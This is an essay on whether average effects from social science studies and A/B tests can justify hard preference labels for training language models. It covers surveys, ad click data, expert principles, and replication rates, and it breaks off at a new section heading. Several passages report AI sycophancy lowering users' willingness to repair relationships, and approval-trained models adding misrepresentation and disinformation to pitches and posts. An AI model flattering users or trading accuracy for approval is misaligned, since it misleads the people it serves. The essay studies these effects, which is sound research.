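# Can average effects from social science studies justify per-example alignment labels?

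## How a study finding becomes a training label

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pre-training. Developers then adjust how the model behaves in post-training. Much of post-training uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response is better. Usually a paid annotator or another model reads the two responses and chooses the label. Some developers instead base the label on research on people. When a survey or an experiment finds that audiences on average react better to one kind of response, a developer can label every response of that kind as the better one, without asking anyone about the particular responses.

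Using a study's average effect to label training examples is inexpensive, and it gives each label more support than one annotator's taste. It also applies a finding about a group to thousands of individual cases. Whether the average can justify those labels depends partly on statistics and partly on what the developer wants the labels for.

### What a randomized experiment measures

In a hypothetical study of how a chatbot should word its answers, a researcher randomly assigns 2,000 readers to see one of two replies to the same question. Both replies give the same answer, but one admits uncertainty and the other sounds confident. Of the 1,000 readers who see the uncertain reply, 600 call it trustworthy, compared with 500 of the 1,000 who see the confident reply.

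The average treatment effect, or average effect for short, is the difference in mean outcome between people who randomly received one version of a message and people who received the other. Write $Y = 1$ for a reader who calls the reply trustworthy and $Y = 0$ for a reader who does not, and the invented study gives

$$\text{average effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{uncertain}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{confident}} = 0.60 - 0.50 = 0.10$$

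In plain words, the uncertain wording raises the share of trusting readers by ten percentage points. (Strictly, this is an estimate. Another 2,000 readers would give a slightly different number.)

Random assignment justifies the word "raises". If a news site instead compared headlines it had run in different months, a headline could get credit for the effect of a busy month. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), a paper on training from such records, warns that time trends may influence both the content and the outcome. Random assignment removes this problem because readers who are skeptical, hurried or fond of chatbots end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and only the wording differs systematically between the groups.

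The individual effect is the difference between how one person would react to each of the two versions. In the invented study, it is +1 if the reader would trust only the uncertain reply, −1 if they would trust only the confident one, and 0 if they would trust both or neither. Researchers can't observe it because each reader saw only one reply. They can still estimate the average effect, which is the mean of the individual effects across all 2,000 readers. That mean equals the difference between the mean reactions to the two replies, and randomization lets researchers estimate each of those means from a different thousand readers. Variation in the effect from person to person is called effect heterogeneity, a term that also covers variation in the average effect between groups or settings.

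### From a mark to a change in the model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses. The developer marks one response as chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other as rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"), and this marking is the pair's per-example label. A hard label marks one response as better without qualification. A soft label gives the probability that people prefer one response to the other, and a conditional label applies only to stated users or situations.

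To learn from such marks, developers need an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score $r$ and makes the probability of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

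If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95 percent. The formula takes into account the prompt and the response, but not the person judging. A population in which a fixed minority always prefers the other response can therefore produce the same score gap as one in which each person's preference varies.

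A reward model is a model that learns from preference pairs to give each response a score. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, built one at Meta for advertisements. Their training minimizes this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 0.05 when it leads by three, but rises above 3 when the rejected response leads by three. The penalty never reaches zero, so with a hard label, increasing the chosen response's lead always lowers it a little more. Developers then use the reward model to score the language model's responses and reinforce those that score high. Too much of this training can make the output worse. Jiang and colleagues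 saw scores keep rising after the ads had started to become irrelevant or repetitive, so they had to choose carefully which saved version of the model to keep.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

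Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it, and $s(y)$ is the first log-probability minus the second. The bracket measures how much further training has shifted the model towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets how much a given shift counts. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry penalty, with these shifts in place of scores.

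Neither loss includes the mark's source, so a mark enters the computation the same way whether a reader made it after comparing these two responses or a developer copied it from a study of other texts.

### Survey majorities as targets

The World Values Survey is a questionnaire on social, political and religious attitudes. Researchers repeat it about every five years and have run it in more than 120 societies. It is an obvious source for anyone who wants a model to reflect values outside the English-speaking world, and developers have turned its group results into training labels fairly directly.

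In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) took 50 questions from the World Values Survey and gave each one answer per culture. For example, on whether men make better political leaders than women, the answer was "disagree" for English and "strongly agree" for Arabic. Where two countries represented one culture, as Jordan and Iraq did for Arabic, they averaged all the answers after checking by hand that the countries were consistent. They then used GPT-4 to help produce ten rewordings of each question, kept the original answer for every rewording, and fine-tuned models on the result (trained them further on this smaller, specialized dataset). The models beat GPT-3.5 at tasks such as detecting hate speech and offensive language, which is evidence that the training was useful but little evidence that a given Iraqi or Jordanian would endorse the answers.

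An "average answer" can also be calculated in several ways. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, tried three ways of reducing the responses to each of 94 survey questions to a single training label: the mean, the median and the most frequent answer. Labels based on the most frequent answer performed clearly worst. Qi, Wang and Wang suggest this is because such a label ignores the order of the scale and carries little information when answers vary widely. A developer who labels data with "the majority view" is therefore choosing one of several ways to summarize the responses.

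Some research in this literature uses majority answers without training on them. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) changed no weights. They put five survey statements, each completed with a country's majority answer, into the prompt before the test question. They also treated the majority answer as correct, after reducing graded answers to two classes. On a ten-point scale, for example, 1 to 5 counted as "disagree" and 6 to 10 as "agree". A question counted as misaligned unless every sampled answer from the model matched the majority. By that standard, Llama3-8B was misaligned with the United States on 117 of 237 questions, and the five examples improved alignment on 73 percent of those. A model whose answers were split in the same proportions as Americans' answers would also fail this standard.

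Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, likewise used majority answers for scoring but not as training labels. They asked the model questions with and without an instruction to answer as a person from a given country, then trained it on the cases in which the instruction changed its answer, about 62,000 examples for 18 countries. With the simplest prompt, the average score for closeness to each country's majority answers rose from 66.2 to 67.3 out of 100.

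As an alternative, *PLURAL* (2026) derives its DPO preference data from individual respondents within a country rather than from the national majority. Such an approach may be needed because Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found in *Aligned but Flattened* that cultural fine-tuning raises a model's alignment scores but reduces the diversity of its answers.

Survey labels rest on a measurement of average opinion. The survey did not randomly assign respondents different texts, so its data can't be used to estimate an average effect. It can show that Jordanians tend to agree with a statement, but not how they would react to a chatbot that agrees with it.

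### Audience tests whose winner becomes the chosen response

Companies get closer to the invented study when they run A/B tests, which are randomized experiments on users. *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes the full process of turning a test into a label. The company splits users at random into two groups and gives both the same interaction except for one exchange, such as a round of dialogue with a game character. It then compares the groups on a business measure, such as the share of users who come back, and uses a t-test to check whether chance alone could easily produce a gap that large. If the gap passes the test, the exchange with the better group average becomes the preferred one. Otherwise, the pair counts as a tie or gives no result.

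They average on purpose, because they think one user's behavior depends on too many personal and outside factors to serve directly as feedback. That is reasonable for behavior such as whether someone returns to a game. But averaging means that a user who would have been happier with the losing version counts as noise.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to product titles on Alibaba's shopping platform in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*. For each item, the platform showed several machine-written titles and one human-written title with equal probability. Any machine-written title with a higher click rate than the human one became the chosen response in a DPO pair, and the human title became the rejected one. Their first model, trained on 50,000 such pairs, wrote titles that beat the human ones only 42.1 percent of the time. They attributed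 this to pairs in which too few people had seen the item for the click rates to be reliable. They then kept the labels hard but weighted each pair by the size of the gain and by whether the same title also won in a parallel run with identical settings, halving the weight if it did not. The deployed system raised clicks by a relative 1.11 percent over human titles.

Meta's version is larger and less strictly controlled. Advertisers there often submit several texts for one ad, with the same image, title and target audience. Jiang and colleagues paired texts with at least 2,000 views each and marked the one with the higher click rate as "more preferred", which gave them about 7 million pairs. They treat clicking or not clicking as a rating, so each text has thousands of raters, which gives a steadier signal than a handful of annotators could. However, the tool that delivered these ads optimizes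 while it tests instead of showing each text to a random half of the audience, so the two click rates in a pair may come from somewhat different people. The reward model picked the better text in about 57 percent of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even so, in a ten-week randomized test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the ad-writing model trained with this reward model raised click rates by 6.7 percent over a model that only imitated good ads. Weak signals from individual pairs can together help increase total clicks, which was Meta's goal.

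Academic work has followed the practice. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, argue that training on texts with measured reader responses raises causal questions from the start. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, fine-tuned models on a news site's randomized headline tests to predict which headline wins. According to *From What Works to Why It Works*, a seminar abstract, firms increasingly fine-tune on A/B test data. In the setting it describes, standard fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7 percent to 43.7 percent. Presumably the word had done well in some tests, and training led the model to use it routinely.

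### Written principles that pick the chosen response

A developer can also write down what a good response looks like and let a model apply the description. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) did this for PsyCoPref, a counseling dataset described in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*. They drew up seven principles with co-authors from social work and psychiatry. A good response shows empathy, speaks to this client's situation, is clear and concise, avoids harmful language, helps clients explore their own thoughts, supports their autonomy and confidence, and fits their stage of change. The last three come from client-centered counseling, for which the paper cites handbooks on motivational interviewing and social work.

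Zhang and colleagues derived the labels mechanically. They collected 26,483 client statements and had four models, drawn from a pool of 20, respond to each. GPT-4o scored every response from 1 to 5 on each of seven principles, and the average became the response's overall score. Two responses formed a training pair only if their overall scores differed by at least one point, which left 34,329 pairs.

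Two professional psychotherapists then judged 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 174. One agreed with the dataset's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170. Agreement was high, but the data excluded close calls. The therapists were asked which response fit the principles and was better overall in their professional judgment, and no clients rated the responses. The check therefore supports the claim that the labels match what trained counselors approve of, but it doesn't show whether the chosen responses help clients more on average, let alone whether they help a particular client. The researchers acknowledge that the weight of each principle should ideally vary with the clinical case.

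The labels in PsyCoPref rest on expert rules, while those in *CultureLLM* and the two advertising systems rest on measured averages. The PsyCoPref labels were easier to learn. Reward models trained on them picked the chosen response in about 98 percent of test pairs, against 57 percent at Meta. But GPT-4o applied the same seven rules to every pair, and the test set again left out close calls. The high accuracy is a sign that the labels are consistent, but they could still be wrong about people.

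Rules and averages are sometimes hard to tell apart. Someone who has read the invented study might add "prefer replies that admit uncertainty" to a list of principles, and a model would then apply it to every pair it labeled. Each label would seem to come from an expert's rule, but its only support would be a ten-point difference between two groups of readers.

### From 2,000 readers to 10,000 labels

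Suppose a developer acts on the invented study and assembles 10,000 preference pairs. Each pair has its own prompt, one response that admits uncertainty, and one that sounds confident. The developer marks the uncertain response as chosen in every pair.

The 400 readers who saw the uncertain reply and did not call it trustworthy leave no trace in these data, and neither do the 500 who trusted the confident one. The size of the effect disappears as well, since a much larger or much smaller gap would have produced the same 10,000 marks. And none of the 2,000 readers ever compared two replies, whereas every label records a comparison. The step from the study to the labels rests on these premises:

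1. "Better" in the label means the thing that the study measured, which here is whether readers call a reply trustworthy.
2. The average effect is real, and it is large enough to matter.
3. What holds of the group also holds of its members, so that the developer does not commit the ecological fallacy of inferring something about individuals from a fact that holds only of groups.
4. Few people react the other way.
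5. Where people do differ, the average is still the best guide to a choice for a user about whom the developer knows nothing.
6. The finding survives transport, that is, its application to people, texts or settings other than those in the study.
7. A hard label for every pair is the right way to write the finding down, and it holds up when someone tests it on individuals.
8. Training on 10,000 labels that all point the same way does not wipe out minority preferences, meaning stable preferences that fewer people hold than hold the opposite one, whether or not those people form a demographic group.

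## What a label claims about a response

The developer in the invented example defines the better reply as the one that more readers call trustworthy, and all 10,000 labels depend on that definition. Under some other definitions of "better", the labels would need evidence that an experiment on average reactions can't provide.

### Four meanings of "chosen"

Suppose one of the 10,000 prompts asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. One response gives a number of days and admits some uncertainty, while the other gives the same number confidently. A developer who marks the uncertain response as chosen could mean any of these:

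1. The person who asked would prefer the uncertain response (a personal claim).
2. The uncertain response is the best single choice for people whom the developer can't tell apart (a best-choice claim).
3. A stated share of people, say 70 percent, prefer the uncertain response (a share claim).
4. The uncertain response is the right one, whatever people prefer (a norm claim).

The personal claim is false if this user, shown both responses, would pick the confident one. To support it, a developer needs the user's own comparison, or enough knowledge of the user to predict it. An average effect describes a group, so it supports the personal claim only if the developer also assumes that nearly everyone reacts in the same direction.

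The best-choice claim is false if the confident response would do better on average among the people who ask such questions, but one user's dislike of the uncertain response does not refute it. An average effect is therefore the right kind of evidence for testing this claim, and a randomized experiment is a good way to measure it. The developer still needs an outcome worth raising and a reason to choose by the average. Decision theory can provide that reason when the developer is choosing on behalf of strangers.

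To support a claim about the share of people who prefer a response, researchers would have to show both responses to a suitable sample of people and record how many pick each. In the invented study, 60 percent of one group trusted the uncertain reply and 50 percent of the other group trusted the confident reply, but no reader compared the two. Someone might trust both and still much prefer one of them. Neither the 60 percent nor the ten-point difference is the share of people who prefer the uncertain reply, so neither should be used as that share in a soft label.

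The norm claim is false if the norm is mistaken or if the response doesn't comply with it. A developer might think that a chatbot should admit uncertainty whenever its answer is uncertain, because not doing so is dishonest. This developer would keep the label even if the confident reply had done ten points better in the study. The average effect matters only if the norm refers to effects on people, as in "give the reply that leaves readers best off".

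### Extension, evidence and authority

A developer also needs a reason to defer to the people behind a label. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on human judgments through a reward model.) Coyne writes about paid annotators, but the distinctions apply just as well to study participants.

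On the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, and the designers may overrule them at will. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. The 2,000 readers in the invented study can't play this role because they never saw the developer's guidelines and weren't selected for agreeing with the developer. If the developer would keep the rule "prefer replies that admit uncertainty" even after the study failed to replicate, the labels extend the developer's own judgment and don't depend on the study.

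In the evidence model, annotators' judgments are evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether it finds a word offensive. For facts, Coyne recommends annotators with relevant knowledge, and a single verdict is usually enough. For community preferences, the annotators should represent the community. Disagreement among them does not mean the labeling failed, and the designer should record the proportion on each side. Coyne calls a yes-or-no measure inappropriate here.

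The invented study is evidence about a factual question, whether the uncertain wording raises trust. If the developer presents the labels as evidence of what the public prefers, Coyne's advice counts against making them hard labels, because the developer was supposed to measure the division of opinion.

On the authority model, annotators decide how the system should behave on the public's behalf, as a small legislature would. Their decision counts because they represent the public, even if nobody can show that it is correct. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group and designers who consent to be bound by its decision. It also helps to ask the group plainly, for instance, whether the system should be able to produce a certain output. The 2,000 readers made no such decision. Respondents to the World Values Survey come closer, since the survey aims to represent whole societies,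 but nobody asked them what a chatbot should say.

These models can combine. The designers may prefer to follow the community's judgment, in which case they should collect labels as the evidence model requires. This is probably the most charitable reading of labels taken from studies, in which the developer has decided to favor whatever audiences react to best and uses research to find out what that is. But that decision is still the developer's. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company credits experts or the public with choices that it largely made itself. A developer can do the same by saying "research shows that people prefer this" when it picked the study, the outcome and the pairs.

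Which model fits depends on the subject. Coyne would let designers settle matters of tone, consult community standards on offensiveness, seek evidence on factual accuracy, and give the public authority over whether a language model should take a stance in a political controversy. An admission of uncertainty such as "I'm not certain" is partly a matter of tone and partly a matter of factual accuracy, because it tells the reader how reliable the answer is. Coyne generally advises separating such dimensions and collecting labels for each. A study of readers' trust could then inform the choice of tone, and someone could separately check whether the answer really is uncertain.

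### Describing a thing and judging it

Even when a rule refers only to observable features, people answer differently depending on whether they are looking for the features or applying the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules for dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned anything with at least one of three features. For example, a meal broke the policy if it was high in sugar, contained a significant amount of fried food, or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

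For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labeled each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, participants saw no rule and only marked which features were present. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting a violation if a participant had marked any of the three features. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. A total of 3,373 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

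Descriptive labels produced more violations than direct judgments did under all four codes, so judging a violation involves more than spotting features. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5 percent for comments to 37.8 percent for meals, and it reached 63 percent among meals on which the descriptive labelers disagreed with each other.

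Balagopalan and colleagues checked some simpler explanations, including that people who read the rule just knew more about the situation. To test this, they had another group look for features after learning, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. That group's answers still differed from the normative ones. Asking for the features before the verdict made no significant difference either. The researchers suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, which isn't a concern when they are only describing features.

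The gap carried over into trained models. Those trained on descriptive labels were worse at predicting people's direct judgments and flagged too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20 to 40 percent noise to the labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data.

A study-based label takes a similar step from description to judgment. The readers in the invented study described a reply as trustworthy or not, and the developer supplied the rule that a trustworthy reply is better. *CultureLLM* does much the same when it turns a survey answer about men as political leaders into the answer a model should give. A respondent can hold an opinion without judging that a chatbot ought to voice it. These cases take a bigger step than the meal policy, where participants at least had a rule that defined a violation in terms of the features. Nobody has told the readers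 that trust is all that matters in a reply.

I would not expect the numbers to carry over, though.

The researchers invented the rules and chose items in which at least one feature was arguable. Comments were the only text in the study, and they had the smallest share of items that differed. The direction of the difference could also change for chatbot responses, since marking one as rejected punishes nobody. The narrower practical lesson is that if a label is supposed to record which response a chatbot should give, someone should ask people that question directly, at least for a sample of the pairs.

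### Clicks, trust, liking and benefit

An experiment yields a separate average effect for each outcome it measures, and these effects can point in opposite directions. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily, is a clear example.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants read about a personal conflict in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the community, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

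In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. But their willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing, was 28 percent lower in the first experiment and 10 percent lower in the live conversations. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, which also found that a single interaction made people less willing to repair the relationship.

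A developer who labels by rated quality would mark the sycophantic response as chosen, and one who labels by willingness to apologize would mark it as rejected. Both could cite the same experiment, and more data wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because it is about what a good response is for. Willingness to apologize is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since some participants in the live conversations may have had little to apologize for.

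Other outcomes separate as well. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model three sets of instructions, ranging from "objective" to strongly sycophantic, and added a baseline version without such instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept wrong answers on a test of truthfulness, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time, against 59.6 percent for the baseline. Yet the people who used the objective version, in policy discussions or for feedback on their emails, found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The quality of their finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. So the version that was most accurate under pressure was the least liked, and on the one measure of practical benefit there was no detectable difference. (With 198 people writing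 emails across four versions, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, and an AI model did the grading.)

The invented study measures trust, which is valuable only when the answer deserves it. Both replies in that study give the same answer. If the answer is right, the uncertain wording leads 100 more readers in every thousand to trust a right answer. If it is wrong, 100 more trust a wrong one. Let $p$ be the share of prompts that the model answers correctly, $g$ the gain to a reader who trusts a right answer, and $l$ the loss to a reader who trusts a wrong one. If the wording raises trust equally in both cases, its average benefit per reader is

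$$0.10\,\big[\,p\,g - (1-p)\,l\,\big]$$

which is positive only when $p > l/(g+l)$. If the gain and the loss are equal, the model must be right more than half the time. If trusting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as trusting a right one does good, as might happen with medical questions, it must be right more than 90 percent of the time. The same ten-point effect on trust can therefore support opposite labels, depending on facts about the model that the study never measured.

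Sometimes the measured outcome is the goal. Meta's goal was clicks, so it could justify its labels without arguing that clicks were a sign of something else. The labels did not show whether more clicks are good for the people who click.

### Training for an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, show what can happen when a model learns from approval alone. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each picked the version they preferred. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the majority's choice. The other, which they call text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience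 members thought of both versions.

Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the trained models' writing for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50 percent would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Type of harm | Share of texts before | Share after |
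|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, for Qwen on social media. Most of the other increases were smaller, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts rose for both models. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported "at least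 78" to 80.

The pattern depended partly on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the training with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic facts, misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Real people shared some of the simulated audience's taste, preferring the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. Those comparisons tested the gain in appeal and didn't establish that training on real people's choices would cause the same harms.

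These labels avoided several weaknesses of the 10,000 invented ones. The audience compared the two actual texts in every pair, so the developers didn't have to apply a finding about one text to another. Each label correctly recorded what most of that audience preferred. Using it to mean "better" caused the trouble, because a shopper can see that a pitch sounds appealing but can't tell from it whether the case is really silicone. A false detail can therefore win the comparison as easily as a true one.

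### Labels that follow a stated norm

Some developers make a norm claim openly. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes the NADA dataset, which they built to align models with a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and jurisprudence. They state that it is not meant to represent the distribution of opinion among Muslims. Under the framework, a response should, among other things, ground its reasoning in Islamic sources where relevant, separate facts from moral judgments, and acknowledge legitimate disagreement among scholars.

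Seven experts worked on the data for about a year. They asked several models questions, rated the answers as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and wrote or approved better answers where a model had failed. This produced 2,782 demonstrations of good answers and 5,386 preference pairs in which the rejected response was an unacceptable answer. The experts dropped a few questions they couldn't agree on.

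A new poll of Jordan and Iraq could show that one of *CultureLLM*'s Arabic answers was wrong, because that answer is supposed to match what people there say. A critic of a NADA label couldn't use a poll and would have to argue that the experts had misapplied the framework or that it was the wrong framework to use.

Norm labels still need checking. Sencar and colleagues had the three senior experts compare models blind on 150 new questions. The experts preferred the model trained with the new demonstrations in 51.3 percent of judgments and the baseline in 14.4 percent, and the rest were ties or joint failures. Adding the preference pairs brought no statistically significant further gain. All three experts favored the new models overall, but they agreed little about individual questions, with an agreement score of 0.142, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Length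 may have helped the new models, since their answers were more than twice as long as the baseline's and longer answers tended to win.

Even people who share a written framework they helped write can agree on which model is better while disagreeing about many individual comparisons. A developer who justifies labels by a norm instead of an average no longer has to show that the audience approves, but must still show that each label applies the norm correctly.

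### Audience reactions as evidence

A defender of study-based labels could fairly object that people's reactions are some of the best evidence of what serves them. Users know things about their own needs that developers don't, and a developer who disregards their reactions may be imposing a personal taste. Coyne similarly argues that the extension model risks elitism and paternalism because a few designers hold the power to decide.

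Users can also recognize flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which some ChatGPT users complained that constant validation made its feedback worthless, while others valued the support. El and Zou suggest that training on real people might do less harm than training did in their simulations, because real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication.

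The objection is right that reactions count, but how much depends on what people could notice and what the researchers asked. Readers can easily tell whether an explanation was clear to them, but are poor judges of whether an unfamiliar drug dose is correct. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The result is good evidence about which chatbot people enjoy talking to, but weak evidence about which one helps them.

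A developer can get better evidence by asking people whether a response was useful instead of whether it appealed to them, or by asking again after they have acted on the advice. Even then, the average reaction is only one piece of evidence, and other evidence may be stronger for a particular pair. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, and the confident response states the figure correctly while the uncertain one hedges about it. The developer already knows that the hedge is unwarranted, so a ten-point gain in trust among readers of a different reply doesn't justify marking the uncertain response as chosen.

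## Whether the average effect is real, and how large it is

Even if readers' trust is the right goal, the developer in the invented example still needs to know whether the ten-point effect would replicate. The size of the effect also matters, even though a hard label keeps only its direction. Researchers are more likely to get the direction of a small effect wrong, and even a slight loss in clarity or accuracy could outweigh a small gain in trust.

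### How often published findings replicate

DARPA, the US defense research agency, funded a research program called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) to find out how far people can rely on published social science. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers came out between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals covering business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology.

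The researchers started from a random sample of 3,900 papers, of which 1,500 were eligible for replication. Every claim had to be a positive result, usually one that had passed the conventional significance threshold of p < 0.05. Selection from those 1,500 was not random, because each paper needed a team with the right expertise and resources. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, and psychology's share rose from 24 to 35 percent along the way. The teams used the original materials where they could, had their designs peer reviewed, and preregistered them, which means they filed their plans before doing the research. They collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they used existing data that the original researchers had not used.

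The replications found a significant effect with the original pattern for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1 percent. When each paper counts once, the figure is 49.3 percent. In 40.4 percent of papers the replication found no significant effect, and in 9.7 percent it found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. So among papers whose replication found a significant effect, about five in six agreed with the original. That is fairly good news for someone who needs only the direction, although a label based on one of the papers that disagreed would be backwards.

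The effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues converted results to a correlation, $r$, wherever possible, and the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Where teams collected new data, as someone repeating a wording experiment would, the median fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

The median replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But with 545 people, the median sample size, a smaller real effect of $r = 0.10$ would reach significance only about two times in three, so some of the replications without a significant result may have missed a real but small effect. Replication Index, a blog on research credibility, describes an optimistic reading in which most original studies had the direction right and selective publication inflated the size. A pessimist could say instead that many of the original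 effects never existed. We can't tell from the replication rate alone which reading is right.

### What counts as a replication

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The table shows five of the measures.

| Measure | What counts as success | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | The original and new results combined are significant in the original direction | 74.8% |
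| Small telescopes | The new data do not rule out an effect that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting | 69.3% |
| Significance and pattern | The new result alone is significant, with the original pattern | 49.3% |
| Bayes factor | The new data favor an effect over no effect by more than ten to one | 35.5% |
| Replication interval | The original estimate lies inside the new study's 95 percent confidence interval | 28.6% |

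The meta-analytic measure is lenient because it counts the original positive result again. The interval measure is stricter because a replication fails if its effect is clearly smaller or larger than the original, even when the direction is the same. Direction matters most for hard labels, but a developer who plans to use the size of the effect should give more weight to the interval measure.

Some decline was bound to happen because of regression to the mean. A study is more likely to pass a significance threshold when chance has pushed its estimate up, so significant results include too many overestimates, and repeat studies tend to find smaller effects. To see how much their own requirement of a positive result contributed, Tyner and colleagues checked every claim in 200 papers and found that 89.6 percent were significant. The requirement therefore excluded few published claims, and most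 of the filtering had probably happened before publication.

They also caution that a failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the new study may have missed the effect or differed in some important but unrecognized way. Their example is a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus the original claim was about. A successful replication can also mislead, because both studies may share the same faulty measure. Even ten successful repeats of the invented study wouldn't show whether readers were right to trust the reply.

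Analysts can also get different results from the same data. In another part of SCORE, at least five independent analysts reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 34 percent of the reanalyses came very close to the original effect size, but 74 percent reached the same conclusion. Another 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and only 2 percent found an effect in the opposite direction.

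### Predicting which results will hold

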